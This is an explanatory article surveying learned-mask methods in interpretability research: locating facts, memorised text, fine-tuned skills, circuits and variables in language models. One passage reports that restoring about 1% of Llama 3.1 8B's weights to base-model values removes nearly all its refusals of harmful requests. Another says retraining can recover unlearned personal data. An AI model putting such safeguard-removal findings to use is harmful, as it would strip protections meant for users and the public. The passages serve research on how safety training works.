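$$\lambda_1 \underbrace{D(U \,\|\, p_{\text{rest}})}_{\text{target facts}} + \lambda_2 \underbrace{D(p_{\text{full}} \,\|\, p_{\text{rest}})}_{\text{other facts}} + \lambda_3 \underbrace{D(p_{\text{full}} \,\|\, p_{\text{rest}})}_{\text{ordinary text}} + \lambda_4\, \overline{\sigma(l)}$$

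where *D* is the KL divergence. Each term has its own purpose:

- **Suppression.** *U* gives every word in the vocabulary the same probability. Training pushes the remaining model towards having no idea how a target sentence ends.
- **Other facts.** The remaining model should match the original on thousands of facts in the same format. Otherwise the mask could simply disable sentences of the form "A ... is a ...".
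- **Ordinary text.** The remaining model should also match the original on Wikipedia articles, so that the mask can't succeed by breaking the model's language.
- **Size.** This is the average probability that a weight belongs to the chosen set.

To check that each term has its intended effect, Bayazit and colleagues left the terms out one at a time and measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between. Without the term for other facts, perplexity rose by about 21,000 on the target facts but also by about 1,700 on the others. Without the term for ordinary text, it rose by 26 on Wikipedia.

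The next table gives the full method's results on GPT-2 Small for the seven WordNet sets. The first row lists the original perplexities, and the other rows list the changes in perplexity.

| Removed | Share removed | Target facts | Other facts | Ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 162.4 | 73.2 | 37.7 |
| Learned set of weights | 1.4% | +590.9 | −0.2 | +0.5 |
| Random weights | 1.4% | +24.3 | +14.6 | +2.2 |
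| Learned set of neurons | 4.7% | +715.9 | +22.2 | +4.1 |
| Random neurons | 4.7% | +23.8 | +8.3 | +8.3 |

The weight masks suppressed the target facts and left everything else almost unchanged. They also suppressed those facts in 20 phrasings absent from training. The neuron masks did more harm to other facts than removing random neurons did, which suggests that the same neurons serve many facts.

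The sets vary widely around this average, though. Perplexity on facts about magnitudes rose from 300 to about 2,500, but on facts about buildings it rose only from 52 to 114. Also, 1.4% of the upper half of GPT-2 Small is around 600,000 weights, which is a lot for at most 19 facts.

There are evidently many sets of weights whose removal suppresses the same facts, and each run of the method finds one of them. When Bayazit and colleagues repeated the search with different random seeds, two sets for the same facts shared only 3% to 4% of their combined weights, compared with about 0.6% for random sets of that size. Removing only the weights common to three runs barely affected the target facts, raising perplexity on them by 7.9. Removing every weight found in any of the three runs raised it by 1,984, compared with 379 for a single run, but also raised perplexity on other facts by 44.9.

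The researchers also tested whether training restores the suppressed knowledge. They used a learned mask to remove the weights for facts relevant to 363 multiple-choice questions, then trained the model to answer such questions. When they trained only a new output layer, the mask lowered accuracy on those questions from 37.2% to 22.8%, close to the 20% expected from guessing, while removing random weights lowered it by only 3.2 points. When they fine-tuned the whole model, the learned mask lowered accuracy by only 3.6 points, so the model could largely recover.

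Bayazit and colleagues also trained a mask for sufficiency, requiring only that the chosen weights express the target facts. Removing those weights from the model raised perplexity on the target facts but also damaged other facts, as it would if the set included shared weights like C. The researchers warn that such a subnetwork may be spurious, because its weights can compute the facts in isolation even if the full model doesn't use those weights to do so. Training for suppression and expression together protected the other facts, but the set grew by about four percentage points, to several times its original size.

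### Memorised text

In all of these experiments, nobody knew the correct answer in advance. Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, created a known answer by planting information in a model. They chose a random 1% of the weight columns in the model's MLP blocks and trained only those columns until the model had memorised a sentence about something new, such as a coronavirus variant. A localisation method then had to find the columns. Each column belongs to one neuron, so their masks have one switch per neuron, which is coarser than one per weight.

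They also tested passages that models had memorised during ordinary training. They collected 505 passages whose last 48 tokens the language model Pythia-2.8B could reproduce almost word for word. They removed the 0.5% of neurons in each layer that a method ranked highest for one passage, then checked how much of that passage and of the others the model still got right.

They compared two learned masks with three other methods. Integrated gradients averages the gradient as the activations go from zero to their normal values. Another method removes one neuron at a time and measures the loss, and the simplest ranks neurons by the size of their contribution. For Pythia-2.8B the results were:

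| Method | Planted columns in its top 1% | Accuracy lost, target passage | Accuracy lost, other passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard concrete mask | 34.3% | 53.2 points | 10.5 points |
| Sigmoid mask, L1 penalty | 37.0% | 45.1 | 7.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 11.6% | 30.3 | 2.1 |
| One neuron at a time | 10.6% | 25.9 | 2.5 |
| Size of contribution | 7.8% | 25.5 | 6.1 |
| Random | 1.0% | 0.3 | 0.3 |

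The masks found about three times as many planted columns as the best alternative. Chang and colleagues think this is because training a mask evaluates many neurons together. Removing neurons one at a time worked poorly, which supports this explanation, since that method measures each neuron's effect exactly but misses how the effects combine.

Even so, the masks missed almost two thirds of the planted columns. Some of the misses may be harmless, because a model that can train 1% of its columns might not need them all. When the researchers planted each sentence in only 0.1% of the columns, both masks found about 48% of those columns.

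The masks were less selective on natural passages, where they also did the most damage to other text. Part of this damage occurred because the masks removed more of the important neurons. On the larger Pythia-6.9B, removing 0.1% of neurons with the hard concrete mask lowered the score on the target passage by 29.2 points and on other passages by 3.8. Integrated gradients had to remove 0.5% of neurons for a similar result, with drops of 32.3 and 4.9 points. Much of the damage was to related text. For example, removing the neurons for one postal address also made GPT2-XL forget other addresses. Either the mask can't isolate the neurons for one passage, or the model uses the same neurons for similar passages.

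This experiment also mixes sufficient and necessary sets of neurons. Chang and colleagues trained the masks to find a few neurons sufficient to reproduce a passage, then removed those neurons to test whether they were necessary. The two sets overlapped enough that, after the removal, the model got about half of each passage wrong, but it still got the rest right.

In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) planted information in selected individual weights. They took the personal details of 1,200 fictional people from the PANORAMA dataset and divided the people into six groups. In models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, they assigned each group its own random 5% of the maskable weights. Training on a person's details could change only the weights assigned to that person's group. Training on ordinary text could change any weight, which preserved the models' general abilities.

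They used the models to test three methods for making a model forget data. Their score is the chance that a weight holding the data ranks as more affected by the method than a weight elsewhere, so 0.5 is no better than random. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best method scored only 0.515, although it had suppressed the addresses well. A simple method that was given the true locations scored 0.915. With this method, the model also leaked the fewest addresses after further training on other people's details, an attack that often brings "forgotten" data back. But for phone and licence numbers, the best of the three methods resisted the attack equally well. None of the three trains a mask, so the results don't show how well a learned mask would find single planted weights.

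### Skills and behaviours from fine-tuning

Fine-tuning offers another way to narrow the search, because it leaves two versions of the same model to compare. Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, looked for a small set of changes that would be sufficient for a new skill. They copied the chosen fine-tuned weights onto the original model, which they call grafting:

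$$\theta = \gamma \odot \theta_{\text{fine-tuned}} + (1-\gamma) \odot \theta_{\text{original}}$$

The mask γ has one value per weight, and ⊙ multiplies the entries one by one. Training starts from the 0.001% of weights that changed most during fine-tuning, then adds or drops some to lower the task loss. It runs for 100 steps at a learning rate of 10 million. The rate is presumably this high because the switches start where the sigmoid is almost flat.

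They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a language model from 2019, on tasks such as judging the sentiment of a review. Grafting fewer than 8,500 weights, about 0.01% of the model, kept at least 95% of the fine-tuned accuracy on every task in the larger of their two data settings. The 95% figure is a little generous because it includes accuracy that guessing would also achieve. On QNLI, where the model decides whether a sentence answers a question, accuracy was 88.0% after fine-tuning and 84.7% after grafting. Guessing gives 50%, so the graft kept 91% of the gain over guessing.

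The grafted weights work only on top of the original model. When Panigrahi and colleagues set the other weights to zero instead, even a mask that kept 90% of the model failed. So the 8,500 weights hold what fine-tuning needed to add, but they are not a circuit for the task, because most of the computation takes place in weights that the original model already had.

The graft also doesn't behave exactly like the fine-tuned model. On tasks with pairs of sentences, the two gave the same answer only 89% of the time. The graft was less overconfident, and on some unfamiliar kinds of text it was at least five points more accurate. These improvements are useful, but the differences show that weight changes left out of the graft also affected the fine-tuned model's behaviour.

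How well a skill localises depends on the fine-tuning method. The results above come from plain stochastic gradient descent. When a model was fine-tuned on a single task with AdamW, a more common optimiser for language models, small grafts worked well only if fine-tuning also penalised how far the weights moved. When the researchers fine-tuned one model on eight tasks together, small grafts worked even with AdamW. The grafts for different tasks overlapped little, but those for similar tasks, such as two kinds of sentiment analysis, overlapped more.

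In *Specialist Mediators*, Asiaee (2026) copied activations, rather than weights, from a fine-tuned model into the original while both processed the same input. In Pythia-410M, copying the outputs of five attention heads or MLP blocks recovered over 90% of the gain in the likelihood of correct answers on two question-answering tasks. But when Asiaee trained small add-on modules of equal size at different locations, their performance depended on more than location. A component can therefore carry a skill without being the best place to train it. The weights that Panigrahi and colleagues found could also be trained to perform the task, since training only those weights from their original values gave 87.4% on QNLI, better than the graft.

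Arora and colleagues asked the opposite question, which changes are necessary for a behaviour. They compared the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B with its base model to find the changes it needs in order to refuse harmful requests. Each of their switches controls a whole row of a weight matrix, and their method ranks all the rows instead of choosing one fixed set. Refusal is a property of a whole answer, so they trained the ranking by reinforcement learning, using scores from a separate model that judged the answers.

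Restoring 1% of the weights to their base-model values removed nearly all refusals. The score on a mathematics test fell from 81.0% to 79.5%, while the score on a general knowledge test rose from 69.1% to 69.5%. The instruction-following score fell slightly more, from 74.7% to 71.7%, but choosing the 1% with a gradient-based ranking lowered it to 47.5%. For a model with 1 billion parameters, the share restored was 2%. Arora and colleagues point out that these results make it risky to release a base model without safeguards alongside its safety-tuned version.

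The refusals depend on these changes, but the changes may not be enough to cause them. Adding the same 1% to the base model might not make it refuse, because refusing may also rely on other things the model learned during instruction tuning, such as how to answer a request at all.

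## Masking inputs, hidden states and learned features

The masks described so far select parts of a network, and the selection is the same for every prompt. A mask can also select tokens of a prompt, dimensions of a hidden state (the vector that a layer passes on), or features computed from that vector. Such masks show more about what information the network uses than about which components process it.

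### Predicting which input tokens matter

Erasure looks for the tokens behind an answer by removing as many tokens as possible without changing the output. De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2020) show in *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* how this can mislead. They trained a small network to read a string of digits and decide whether one digit, say 8, occurs more often than another, say 1. Erasure cuts a string with more 8s than 1s down to a single 8, since the answer is still yes. But the network gets over 99% of test strings right, so it must be counting both digits. De Cao and colleagues use the term hindsight bias for this problem, where a token may turn out to be removable even though the network used it.

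Their method, DiffMask, trains small classifiers to predict which tokens the network can do without. For each prompt, it works as follows:

1. Run the frozen model on the full prompt and store the hidden states.
2. At each layer up to a chosen depth, let a classifier read each token's embedding and hidden state and vote to keep or drop the token. A single vote to drop is enough.
3. Replace each dropped token with a learned vector *b*, so that the model receives $\hat{x}_i = z_i x_i + (1 - z_i)\, b$.
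4. Run the model again on the masked prompt and compare the two outputs.

Training adjusts the classifiers and *b* over a whole dataset. The aim is to keep as few tokens as possible, subject to a limit on how far the output can move:

$$\min \sum_{x} (\text{tokens kept}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad D(y \,\|\, \hat{y}) \le m$$

*D* is the KL divergence between the original and masked outputs, and the user sets the margin *m* (e.g. 0.5 for sentiment classification). Gradient descent can't enforce the limit $D \le m$ directly, so training minimises the number of tokens kept plus $\lambda(D - m)$. It raises λ when *D* is above *m* and lowers it when *D* is below. The user therefore chooses how much error to allow instead of a fixed penalty per token. The votes are sampled from a hard concrete distribution. Learning *b* avoids arbitrarily setting it to zero.

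The classifiers avoid hindsight bias in the digit task because they have too little information to identify a single digit that would be enough by itself. The network's first layer combines each digit with the query (which two digits to compare), and a later layer does the counting. If the query is 8 and 1, a classifier that reads the first layer's state for one digit can rule out a 5 as irrelevant. It can't determine that a particular 8 would be enough, because the state contains nothing about the rest of the string, so it has to keep every 8 and every 1. A classifier that reads only the embeddings doesn't have access to the query either, so it keeps everything.

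A variant of DiffMask masks hidden states instead of tokens. De Cao and colleagues compared its results on the digit task with the correct answer, which gives equal weight to every state holding one of the two queried digits. The average Jensen–Shannon divergence from the correct answer, another measure of the distance between distributions, was 0.00 for DiffMask and 0.27 for both exact erasure and integrated gradients. This test suits DiffMask, though, because the correct answer follows a rule that applies to each position separately, and its classifiers can learn that kind of rule. In a larger model, a classifier might be too weak to detect that the model ignores a token, and so keep it.

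Optimising a separate mask for each example caused another problem in a BERT sentiment classifier. Without the shared classifiers, training masked out every hidden state at every layer, because it had learned a replacement vector for that one example that was enough on its own to produce the right output. A single vector shared by thousands of examples with different answers can't produce the right output for all of them.

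De Cao and colleagues also tested how often gradient descent finds the best mask. They turned off the classifiers and trained a separate mask for each sentence of up to 25 words. A sentence that short has at most 34 million subsets of words, few enough to find the best mask by exact search. The trained masks were optimal for 33% of sentences, compared with 9% for REINFORCE.

### Neurons that flip a decision

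In *Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking* (De Cao, Schmid and colleagues, 2021), part of the same group looked for the few neurons that would have to change for a model to decide differently. They used an LSTM language model with 1,300 hidden units. After "doctors", for example, the model should prefer "admire" to "admires", and the method tries to reverse that preference by overwriting some of the units at the word "doctors":

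$$\hat{h} = m \odot h + (1 - m) \odot b$$

Units with a mask value of 0 take their values from a learned vector *b*, though the paper's formula uses 1 for these units. Training minimises the probability of the word the model preferred divided by the probability of the alternative. It also limits the number of units changed and penalises changes to the model's other predictions.

Overwriting five units at the subject reversed 88.8% of the model's choices between singular and plural verbs. For choices between "he" and "she" in sentences about people's jobs, overwriting an average of 5.7 units reversed 95.8%. When the method overwrote the same units at every word, it needed an average of 3.3 units to reverse 99.3% and 100% of these choices, respectively.

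Earlier researchers had set units to zero one at a time and identified units 776 and 988 as carrying grammatical number. The mask selected unit 776 in all 25 runs and unit 988 in 44% of them when units could be changed at every word, but it never selected either when they could be changed only at the subject. De Cao and colleagues suspect that the units it did select at the subject start a memory that the model then keeps elsewhere. Which neurons appear to control a decision therefore depends on when the experimenter intervenes.

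Even if forcing a neuron to a particular value flips a decision, the neuron may not control that decision in normal use. Many of the learned values are close to −1 or 1, the limits for an LSTM unit, and may be rare on ordinary text. The paper also concludes that the units have no other discernible role, but it tested them on sentences generated from templates, where other roles had little chance to appear.

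### Swapping a hypothesised variable between prompts

Taking the new values from another prompt guarantees that they are ones the model actually produces. Davies, Nadeau and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Variable Binding Circuitry with Desiderata*, used such swaps to find where the language model LLaMA-13B retrieves the value of a variable *x* in simple arithmetic problems. The user describes the desired components through requirements, or desiderata. Each consists of examples with an original prompt, an alternative prompt and the answer that the model should give once the chosen components carry their activations from the alternative prompt. Davies and colleagues used two:

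- **Value dependence.** The alternative prompt gives *x* a different value. After the swap, the model should give the alternative prompt's answer.
- **Operation invariance.** The alternative prompt replaces addition with subtraction, or the reverse. After the swap, the answer should stay the same.

They trained a mask over all 1,640 attention heads and MLP blocks, with a penalty on the number swapped. It selected nine heads and one MLP block, which met the first requirement on 84% of test problems and the second on 82%. A mask trained only on the first requirement, value dependence, scored 93% on the first and 11% on the second. It selected ten MLP blocks, mostly in later layers. These blocks probably write the finished answer. Swapping them changes the output whichever part of the problem has changed, so the first requirement alone can't distinguish them from components that fetch *x*. The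 full mask also worked on problems with multiplication, which were not in its training data. All these percentages count only the first digit of the answer.

Mueller and colleagues use the same idea in MIB, under the name desiderata-based masking (DBM), to choose dimensions within a single hidden vector. Suppose the right answer to a multiple-choice prompt is "D", in fourth place, and the right answer to the counterfactual prompt is "R", in second place. If the chosen dimensions carry the answer's *position*, replacing them with their values from the counterfactual prompt should make the model answer "B", the second letter in the original prompt. If they carry the answer's *letter*, the model should answer "R". Training adjusts the mask so that the model's output matches the answer the hypothesis predicts.

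MIB's version has no size penalty, so nothing pushes the mask to leave out dimensions that make no difference. Other versions do, such as the one in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025), which masks singular vectors of the activations (similar to principal components) and penalises the number selected. Arora and colleagues use the name DBM for a circuit-finding mask with an L1 penalty, so the abbreviation can mean different things in different papers.

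### Raw dimensions, principal components and sparse-autoencoder features

Selecting individual dimensions of a hidden vector may not isolate a single variable. Suppose a vector has two dimensions and stores one variable as their sum and another as their difference. Swapping either dimension, or both, then changes both variables. Distributed alignment search (DAS) deals with this by learning directions in the vector space, trained on the same kind of swaps, and swapping only the part of the vector that lies along them.

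DBM can also choose among features found by other methods, such as principal components or the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Principal components are the directions along which the activations vary most. An SAE is a separately trained network that rewrites an activation as a combination of learned features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers often interpret these learned features as the concepts that the model uses.

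The table gives Mueller and colleagues' results for Llama 3.1 8B. Each score is the percentage of swaps after which the model gives the predicted answer, averaged over layers, with the best layer's score in brackets. "Whole vector" means swapping every component of the vector.

| Variable | DAS | DBM, raw dimensions | DBM, principal components | DBM, SAE features | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
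| Answer position, simple questions | 77 (91) | 66 (73) | 53 (74) | 58 (65) | 46 (68) |
| Answer letter, simple questions | 94 (100) | 86 (100) | 65 (99) | 80 (99) | 77 (100) |
| Answer position, science questions | 74 (84) | 69 (82) | 72 (83) | 55 (67) | 47 (72) |
| Answer letter, science questions | 88 (99) | 85 (100) | 84 (100) | 74 (94) | 68 (100) |
| Carried digit in addition | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 37 (56) | 38 (55) | 35 (45) |
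| Continent of a city | 75 (83) | 68 (80) | 62 (74) | 64 (72) | 53 (62) |
| Country of a city | 58 (64) | 53 (59) | 48 (54) | 50 (57) | 47 (53) |
| Language of a city | 63 (70) | 58 (64) | 53 (57) | 55 (57) | 47 (57) |

DAS has the highest layer average in every row. SAE features do worse than raw dimensions in every row, and principal components do better than raw dimensions in only one. The averages over the eight variables are 72.9 for DAS, 66.5 for raw dimensions, and 59.3 each for principal components and SAE features. Mueller and colleagues suspect that the roughly 100 training examples for the simple questions were too few to compute good principal components.

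The scores for SAE features depend on the quality of the autoencoder as well as the choice of features. An SAE never reconstructs an activation perfectly, and MIB adds the original prompt's reconstruction error back after every swap. A mask over the features therefore cannot swap any information about the variable that the error contains.

The best-layer scores for answer letters mean little, because swapping the whole vector at the last layer and last token necessarily carries over the other prompt's answer. Even this whole-vector baseline therefore reaches 100.

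The results for the carried digit in addition depend heavily on the choice of prompt pairs. Replacing the carry in 17 + 25 with the carry from 30 + 47, which is zero, should change the answer from 42 to 32. DAS appeared to find the carry variable in the middle layers when tested on pairs that differed only in the carry, but it failed completely on random pairs. In the first set of pairs, the tens digit of the answer changes exactly when the carry does. Mueller and colleagues conclude that DAS had probably found the tens digit, and that these models may not have a separate carry variable.

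More flexible methods have since beaten DAS. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report that adding non-linear functions to DAS raised the score for a city's country from 58 to 70 and for its language from 63 to 72. They warn that a flexible enough function can find almost any variable, even one the model doesn't have.

### Masks over SAE features in Gemma 9B

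SAE features may still be useful for circuits, where the aim is to learn which concepts matter without naming them in advance. There are many features to choose from. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), one SAE after each of a model's 26 layers gives 425,984 features, of which 10,700 to 31,100 differ between the two prompts in a typical pair. Earlier feature circuits used three SAEs per layer, which would be 240 for an 80-layer model.

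*Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B*, an interim report posted online, uses only four SAEs, placed on the residual stream about ten layers apart. Everything that later layers receive passes through these points. All the prompts for a task follow one template, so each feature can have a separate switch at each token position. A removed feature takes its average value at that position, so the circuit can leave out features that are equally active in every prompt, such as one for Python code. Training uses continuous sparsification and makes the circuit's logit difference match the model's.

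The method also leaves out the SAEs' reconstruction errors. Earlier work kept each error as an extra node, but a worse SAE leaves more information in its error, so the circuit then seems to need fewer features. Arora and colleagues, who also mask SAE features, keep the error but give it its own attribution score.

One of the Gemma circuits recovered 95% of the model's logit difference with fewer than 20 features. A circuit for matching verbs to subjects across a relative clause ("The carpenters that the dancers praise" should continue with "are") had 55 features. On every task, the masks needed fewer features than integrated gradients to reach the same faithfulness. The difference was small for verbs and large for looking up names in a Python dictionary, where integrated gradients never got above 50% faithfulness. IOI needed many features because each name needs a feature in all four SAEs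 to reach the output.

Removing the whole 55-feature circuit reduced the model's preference for the right verb to zero, so the model depends on these features. The dictionary task provided a better test. In this task, the model should predict an error message if the name isn't a key. The circuit relied on features that detect repeated tokens, which suggested that the model would make a mistake if the name was stored as a *value*. On such a prompt, Gemma gave a number a probability of 66% and the start of the error message only 8%. As with Gao and colleagues' circuit for nested lists, examining this circuit led to a correct prediction of a mistake by the full model, though the report shows only one example.

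In the comments, one researcher who reviewed the work asked where the arrows in the circuit diagrams came from, since the method only selects features. The team agreed that the method finds no edges and said the arrows were meant to show the direction of attention. Another reviewer called it unprincipled to skip layers, arguing that a single SAE on the last layer could reproduce the model's behaviour almost perfectly but would reveal nothing about how the model arrived at it. The team accepted that their circuits can miss how and when the model computes something, but argued that knowing what information passes through a few points is still useful. They hadn't compared their four SAEs with a denser set.

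A reviewer also pointed out that learned masks did only about as well as ACDC in Conmy and colleagues' tests. The team replied that those tests measured overlap with circuits found by hand, and that SAE features might suit masks better than heads and MLP blocks do. They hadn't tried the same comparison on neurons, so it isn't clear how much of the advantage comes from the features. Another commenter compared the method to lasso regression, which tends to pick one variable from a related group and to miss variables that matter only in combination. Someone reusing the code found that a bug in computing the average activations adds random error to the values that replace removed features. Nobody in the discussion established how much this affects the results.

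## Choosing the training target and what replaces removed parts

The output that the circuit should reproduce and the values that replace removed parts shape a learned mask as much as its switches do. Conmy and colleagues changed both when they adapted subnetwork probing to circuit discovery. The original method trained the mask to predict correct labels and set removed parts to zero. Their version trains the mask to match the full model's output and gives removed parts counterfactual activations, which come from another prompt. Training then finds the parts that make the model's output differ between the two prompts, rather than a part of the network that can do the task.

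### Labels, the model's output and the logit difference

The label loss is the negative logarithm of the circuit's probability for the correct answer. The KL divergence depends on the whole next-token distribution, while the logit difference depends on only two scores. Training can either maximize the logit difference or match it to the model's value.

Suppose the full model gives the right answer a probability of 0.70 and a wrong answer the remaining 0.30. Here are three circuits that a mask might produce:

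| | Right answer | Wrong answer | Other words | Label loss | Logit difference | KL from the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.85 | 0 |
| Circuit A | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.85 | 0 |
| Circuit B | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 | 4.60 | 0.78 |
| Circuit C | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.90 | 2.66 | 0.85 | 2.30 |

Circuit B has the lowest label loss, lower even than the full model's. Training that maximises the logit difference would also favour B, because its logit difference is 5.4 times the model's. But B is a poor description of a model that gives its answer only 70% probability. Matching the model's logit difference rules out B but can't separate A from C, which gives 90% of its probability to words that are neither answer. Of these training targets, only the KL divergence favours A over both B and C.

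This matters most for models that make mistakes. Suppose the 0.30 comes from a head that favours the wrong answer. Removing that head lowers both the label loss and the size penalty, so the mask will drop the part that explains the errors. Li and Janson add that a model may give up some accuracy on one task to do better on other text, and a description of its behaviour should include the parts responsible. Under KL, no circuit can score better than the full model, because the full model scores zero, the lowest possible value.

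KL also provides more training signal per prompt, because the model's output gives a target probability for every token in the vocabulary, while a label identifies only the correct one.

Averaging the logit difference over prompts can also hide wrong answers. A circuit with a logit difference of −0.5 on nine prompts and 13 on a tenth averages 0.85, the same as the model in the table, even though it gives the wrong answer a higher logit on nine of the ten prompts.

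Conmy and colleagues had trouble using the logit difference in ACDC. In one IOI run, an early version of the algorithm produced circuits with values from 1.5 to 5.0, on both sides of the reference value of 3.55. If the goal is to match the model, removing a helpful edge brings the circuit closer to the target when its value is too high, but further away when it is too low. This makes ACDC even more sensitive to the order in which it tests edges. Order should matter less for a learned mask because training can reopen a switch. Conmy and colleagues found KL the "least flawed" of the measures they tried, though it did badly on the docstring task.

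In the 2024 version of their DiscoGP paper, Yu and colleagues argue that KL over the whole vocabulary is the wrong target. They say a circuit for IOI only has to choose between "Mary" and "John", so training shouldn't penalize it for changing the probability of unrelated words.

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* gives some idea of what the choice costs. It trained Edge Pruning masks from different random starts, once with KL and once with a cross-entropy loss on the task's answer:

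| Task | Target | Average edges | Accuracy | Overlap of the least similar pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Task answer | 320 | 98.7% | 6% |
| IOI | KL | 499 | 97.0% | 34% |
| Docstring | Task answer | 1,749 | 99.8% | 11% |
| Docstring | KL | 3,428 | 88.3% | 34% |

The overlap is the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. KL gave larger and less accurate circuits, but they overlapped much more from run to run. Their size doesn't explain the overlap on IOI, since random circuits of 499 edges would overlap by less than 1%. The paper attributes it to matching the whole vocabulary, which forces the mask to keep edges that maintain the overall output. Those edges aren't needed to choose between two names, so keeping them is a flaw if the circuit is meant to explain only that choice, but not if it is meant to explain the model's whole output distribution.

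One can also compute KL over only the candidate answers, after rescaling their probabilities to sum to 1. With two candidates, this KL depends only on the logit difference, so circuit C would again look perfect.

Mueller and colleagues treat doing the task well and behaving like the model as equally legitimate aims, and they score each separately in MIB. A single mask can't reliably achieve both when the model is often wrong.

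### DiscoGP's three-part loss

The final version of the DiscoGP paper, by Yu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity*, trains masks on weights and edges with a loss that has three terms. For one prompt *x*, it is

$$\underbrace{-\log p_m(\hat{y} \mid x)}_{\text{fidelity}} \;+\; \lambda_c \underbrace{\Big(-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log p_{1-m}(y_k \mid x)\Big)}_{\text{complement}} \;+\; \lambda_s \underbrace{\big(\overline{\sigma(l_\theta)} + \overline{\sigma(l_E)}\big)}_{\text{sparsity}}$$

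**Fidelity.** Here $\hat{y}$ is the full model's top answer, whether or not it is correct, and $p_m$ is the circuit's output. When the model is wrong, the circuit has to make the same error, which a label loss would discourage. But the term doesn't account for the model's confidence in its answer. In the earlier example, the model's top answer is correct, so this term equals the label loss and is lower for circuit B than for circuit A. In the tests on factual questions, the labels and the model's top answers are always the same because Yu and colleagues kept only the prompts that GPT-2 answers correctly.

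**Complement.** The complement is the model without the circuit, and $p_{1-m}$ is its output. The $y_k$ are the *K* possible answers. This term is lowest when the complement gives them all the same probability. With two answers, it is 0.69 when the complement gives each 50% and 2.31 when it gives either one 99%. Penalizing a confident wrong answer makes sense because a complement that reliably outputs the wrong name must still contain something that distinguishes the two names.

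The last term, which encourages sparsity, adds the average probability that a weight stays to the average probability that an edge stays. GPT-2 Small has about 2,600 times as many weights as edges, so removing one edge reduces the penalty as much as removing about 2,600 weights.

The complement term is meant to include backup components in the circuit. If either of two heads can copy "Mary" to the output, fidelity and sparsity together favour keeping only one, but the complement term pushes the mask to include both. It has no such effect if both heads depend on an earlier component that is already in the circuit, because the complement fails without that component anyway.

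On IOI, DiscoGP kept 1.79% of GPT-2 Small's weights and 2.03% of its edges. The circuit's accuracy was 100%, and its complement's was 49.2%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The circuit's KL divergence from the full model was 0.020, but this was calculated over only the candidate answers, so it isn't comparable with Edge Pruning's figures, which cover the whole vocabulary.

A complement that scores at chance is weak evidence that the circuit is complete. Yu and colleagues also tested edge attribution patching, which has no complement term, on sentences such as "Many girls insulted themselves". Its circuit scored 95.3% and the complement 56.3%. On IOI, the circuit from ACDC scored 51.6% and its complement 50.6%, so neither could do the task. Removing a few per cent of a model's edges can break it. DiscoGP's loss doesn't guard against this, because it lacks terms like those Bayazit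 and colleagues used to preserve the model's performance on other facts and ordinary text. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* also found many different circuits for the same task with this loss, so the complement term doesn't lead to a single circuit.

### What a removed part still sends

The second choice is the replacement. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier circuit studies and found that no two removed parts in quite the same way. They conclude that the task a circuit has to perform depends partly on the method of removal, because different replacements leave different information in place:

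| Replacement | What the removed part sends | What the circuit still gets from it |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Nothing | Nothing, not even the part's usual constant output |
| Mean | Its average output over a set of prompts | Whatever those prompts have in common |
| Resampled | Its output on another prompt, chosen at random | What the prompts have in common, plus details of the wrong prompt |
| Counterfactual | Its output on the paired prompt | Whatever the two prompts have in common |
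| Trained constant | A fixed value that training chooses | Whatever fixed signal helps the circuit most |

The effect of replacing an activation with a mean depends on which prompts are averaged. A mean over IOI prompts, like a counterfactual activation, keeps the information that a name comes next, while a mean over ordinary text removes it. If prompts differ in length and only one reaches the last token position, the mean there is that prompt's own activation, so it can leak information about the prompt. Li and Janson avoid this by pooling the later positions.

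Replacing a part can raise the loss through deletion, where the rest of the model lacks information it needs, or through what Li and Janson call spoofing, where the replacement supplies false information. For example, a resampled activation may indicate to later layers that a different name was repeated. It may also conflict with the outputs of other parts and produce activations unlike any the model had in training.

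A softened version of their example shows how large the second effect can be. A model sees two equally common inputs, relies on one component to tell them apart, and assigns 99% probability to the right answer on each. If the component sends a value that means "unknown", the model can do no better than assign 50% to each answer, which gives a KL divergence of 0.64 from its normal output. If the component sends the value for the other input, the model assigns 99% to the wrong answer, and the divergence is 4.50. Resampling picks the other input half the time, so the average divergence is 2.25, of which only 0.64 reflects the missing information.

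### Constants trained with the mask

Li and Janson's solution, optimal ablation, replaces a removed part's output with the constant *a*\* that minimises *g*(*a*), the average loss over all prompts when the part always outputs *a*.

The proof that no other uninformative replacement can do better takes one step. Any replacement that is independent of the prompt amounts to drawing a value *A* at random and sending it. Its expected loss is an average of *g* over the possible draws, and an average can't be lower than the minimum:

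$$\mathbb{E}_A\big[g(A)\big] \;\ge\; \min_a g(a) = g(a^*)$$

Zero and the mean are special cases in which the draw always gives the same value, and resampling draws from the part's outputs on other prompts. If any of these gives a higher loss than the optimal constant, the excess must come from spoofing, since neither replacement contains any information about the current prompt. The proof doesn't cover counterfactual activations, which depend on the current prompt and may carry useful information about it.

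There is no formula for *a*\*, so Li and Janson look for it by gradient descent, starting from the mean. When they train a mask, they update the constants at the same time, and all the removed edges from one component carry the same constant. This works with hard concrete masks and UGS. It doesn't suit ACDC or attribution, because the best constants change with the circuit and retraining them for every candidate would take too long.

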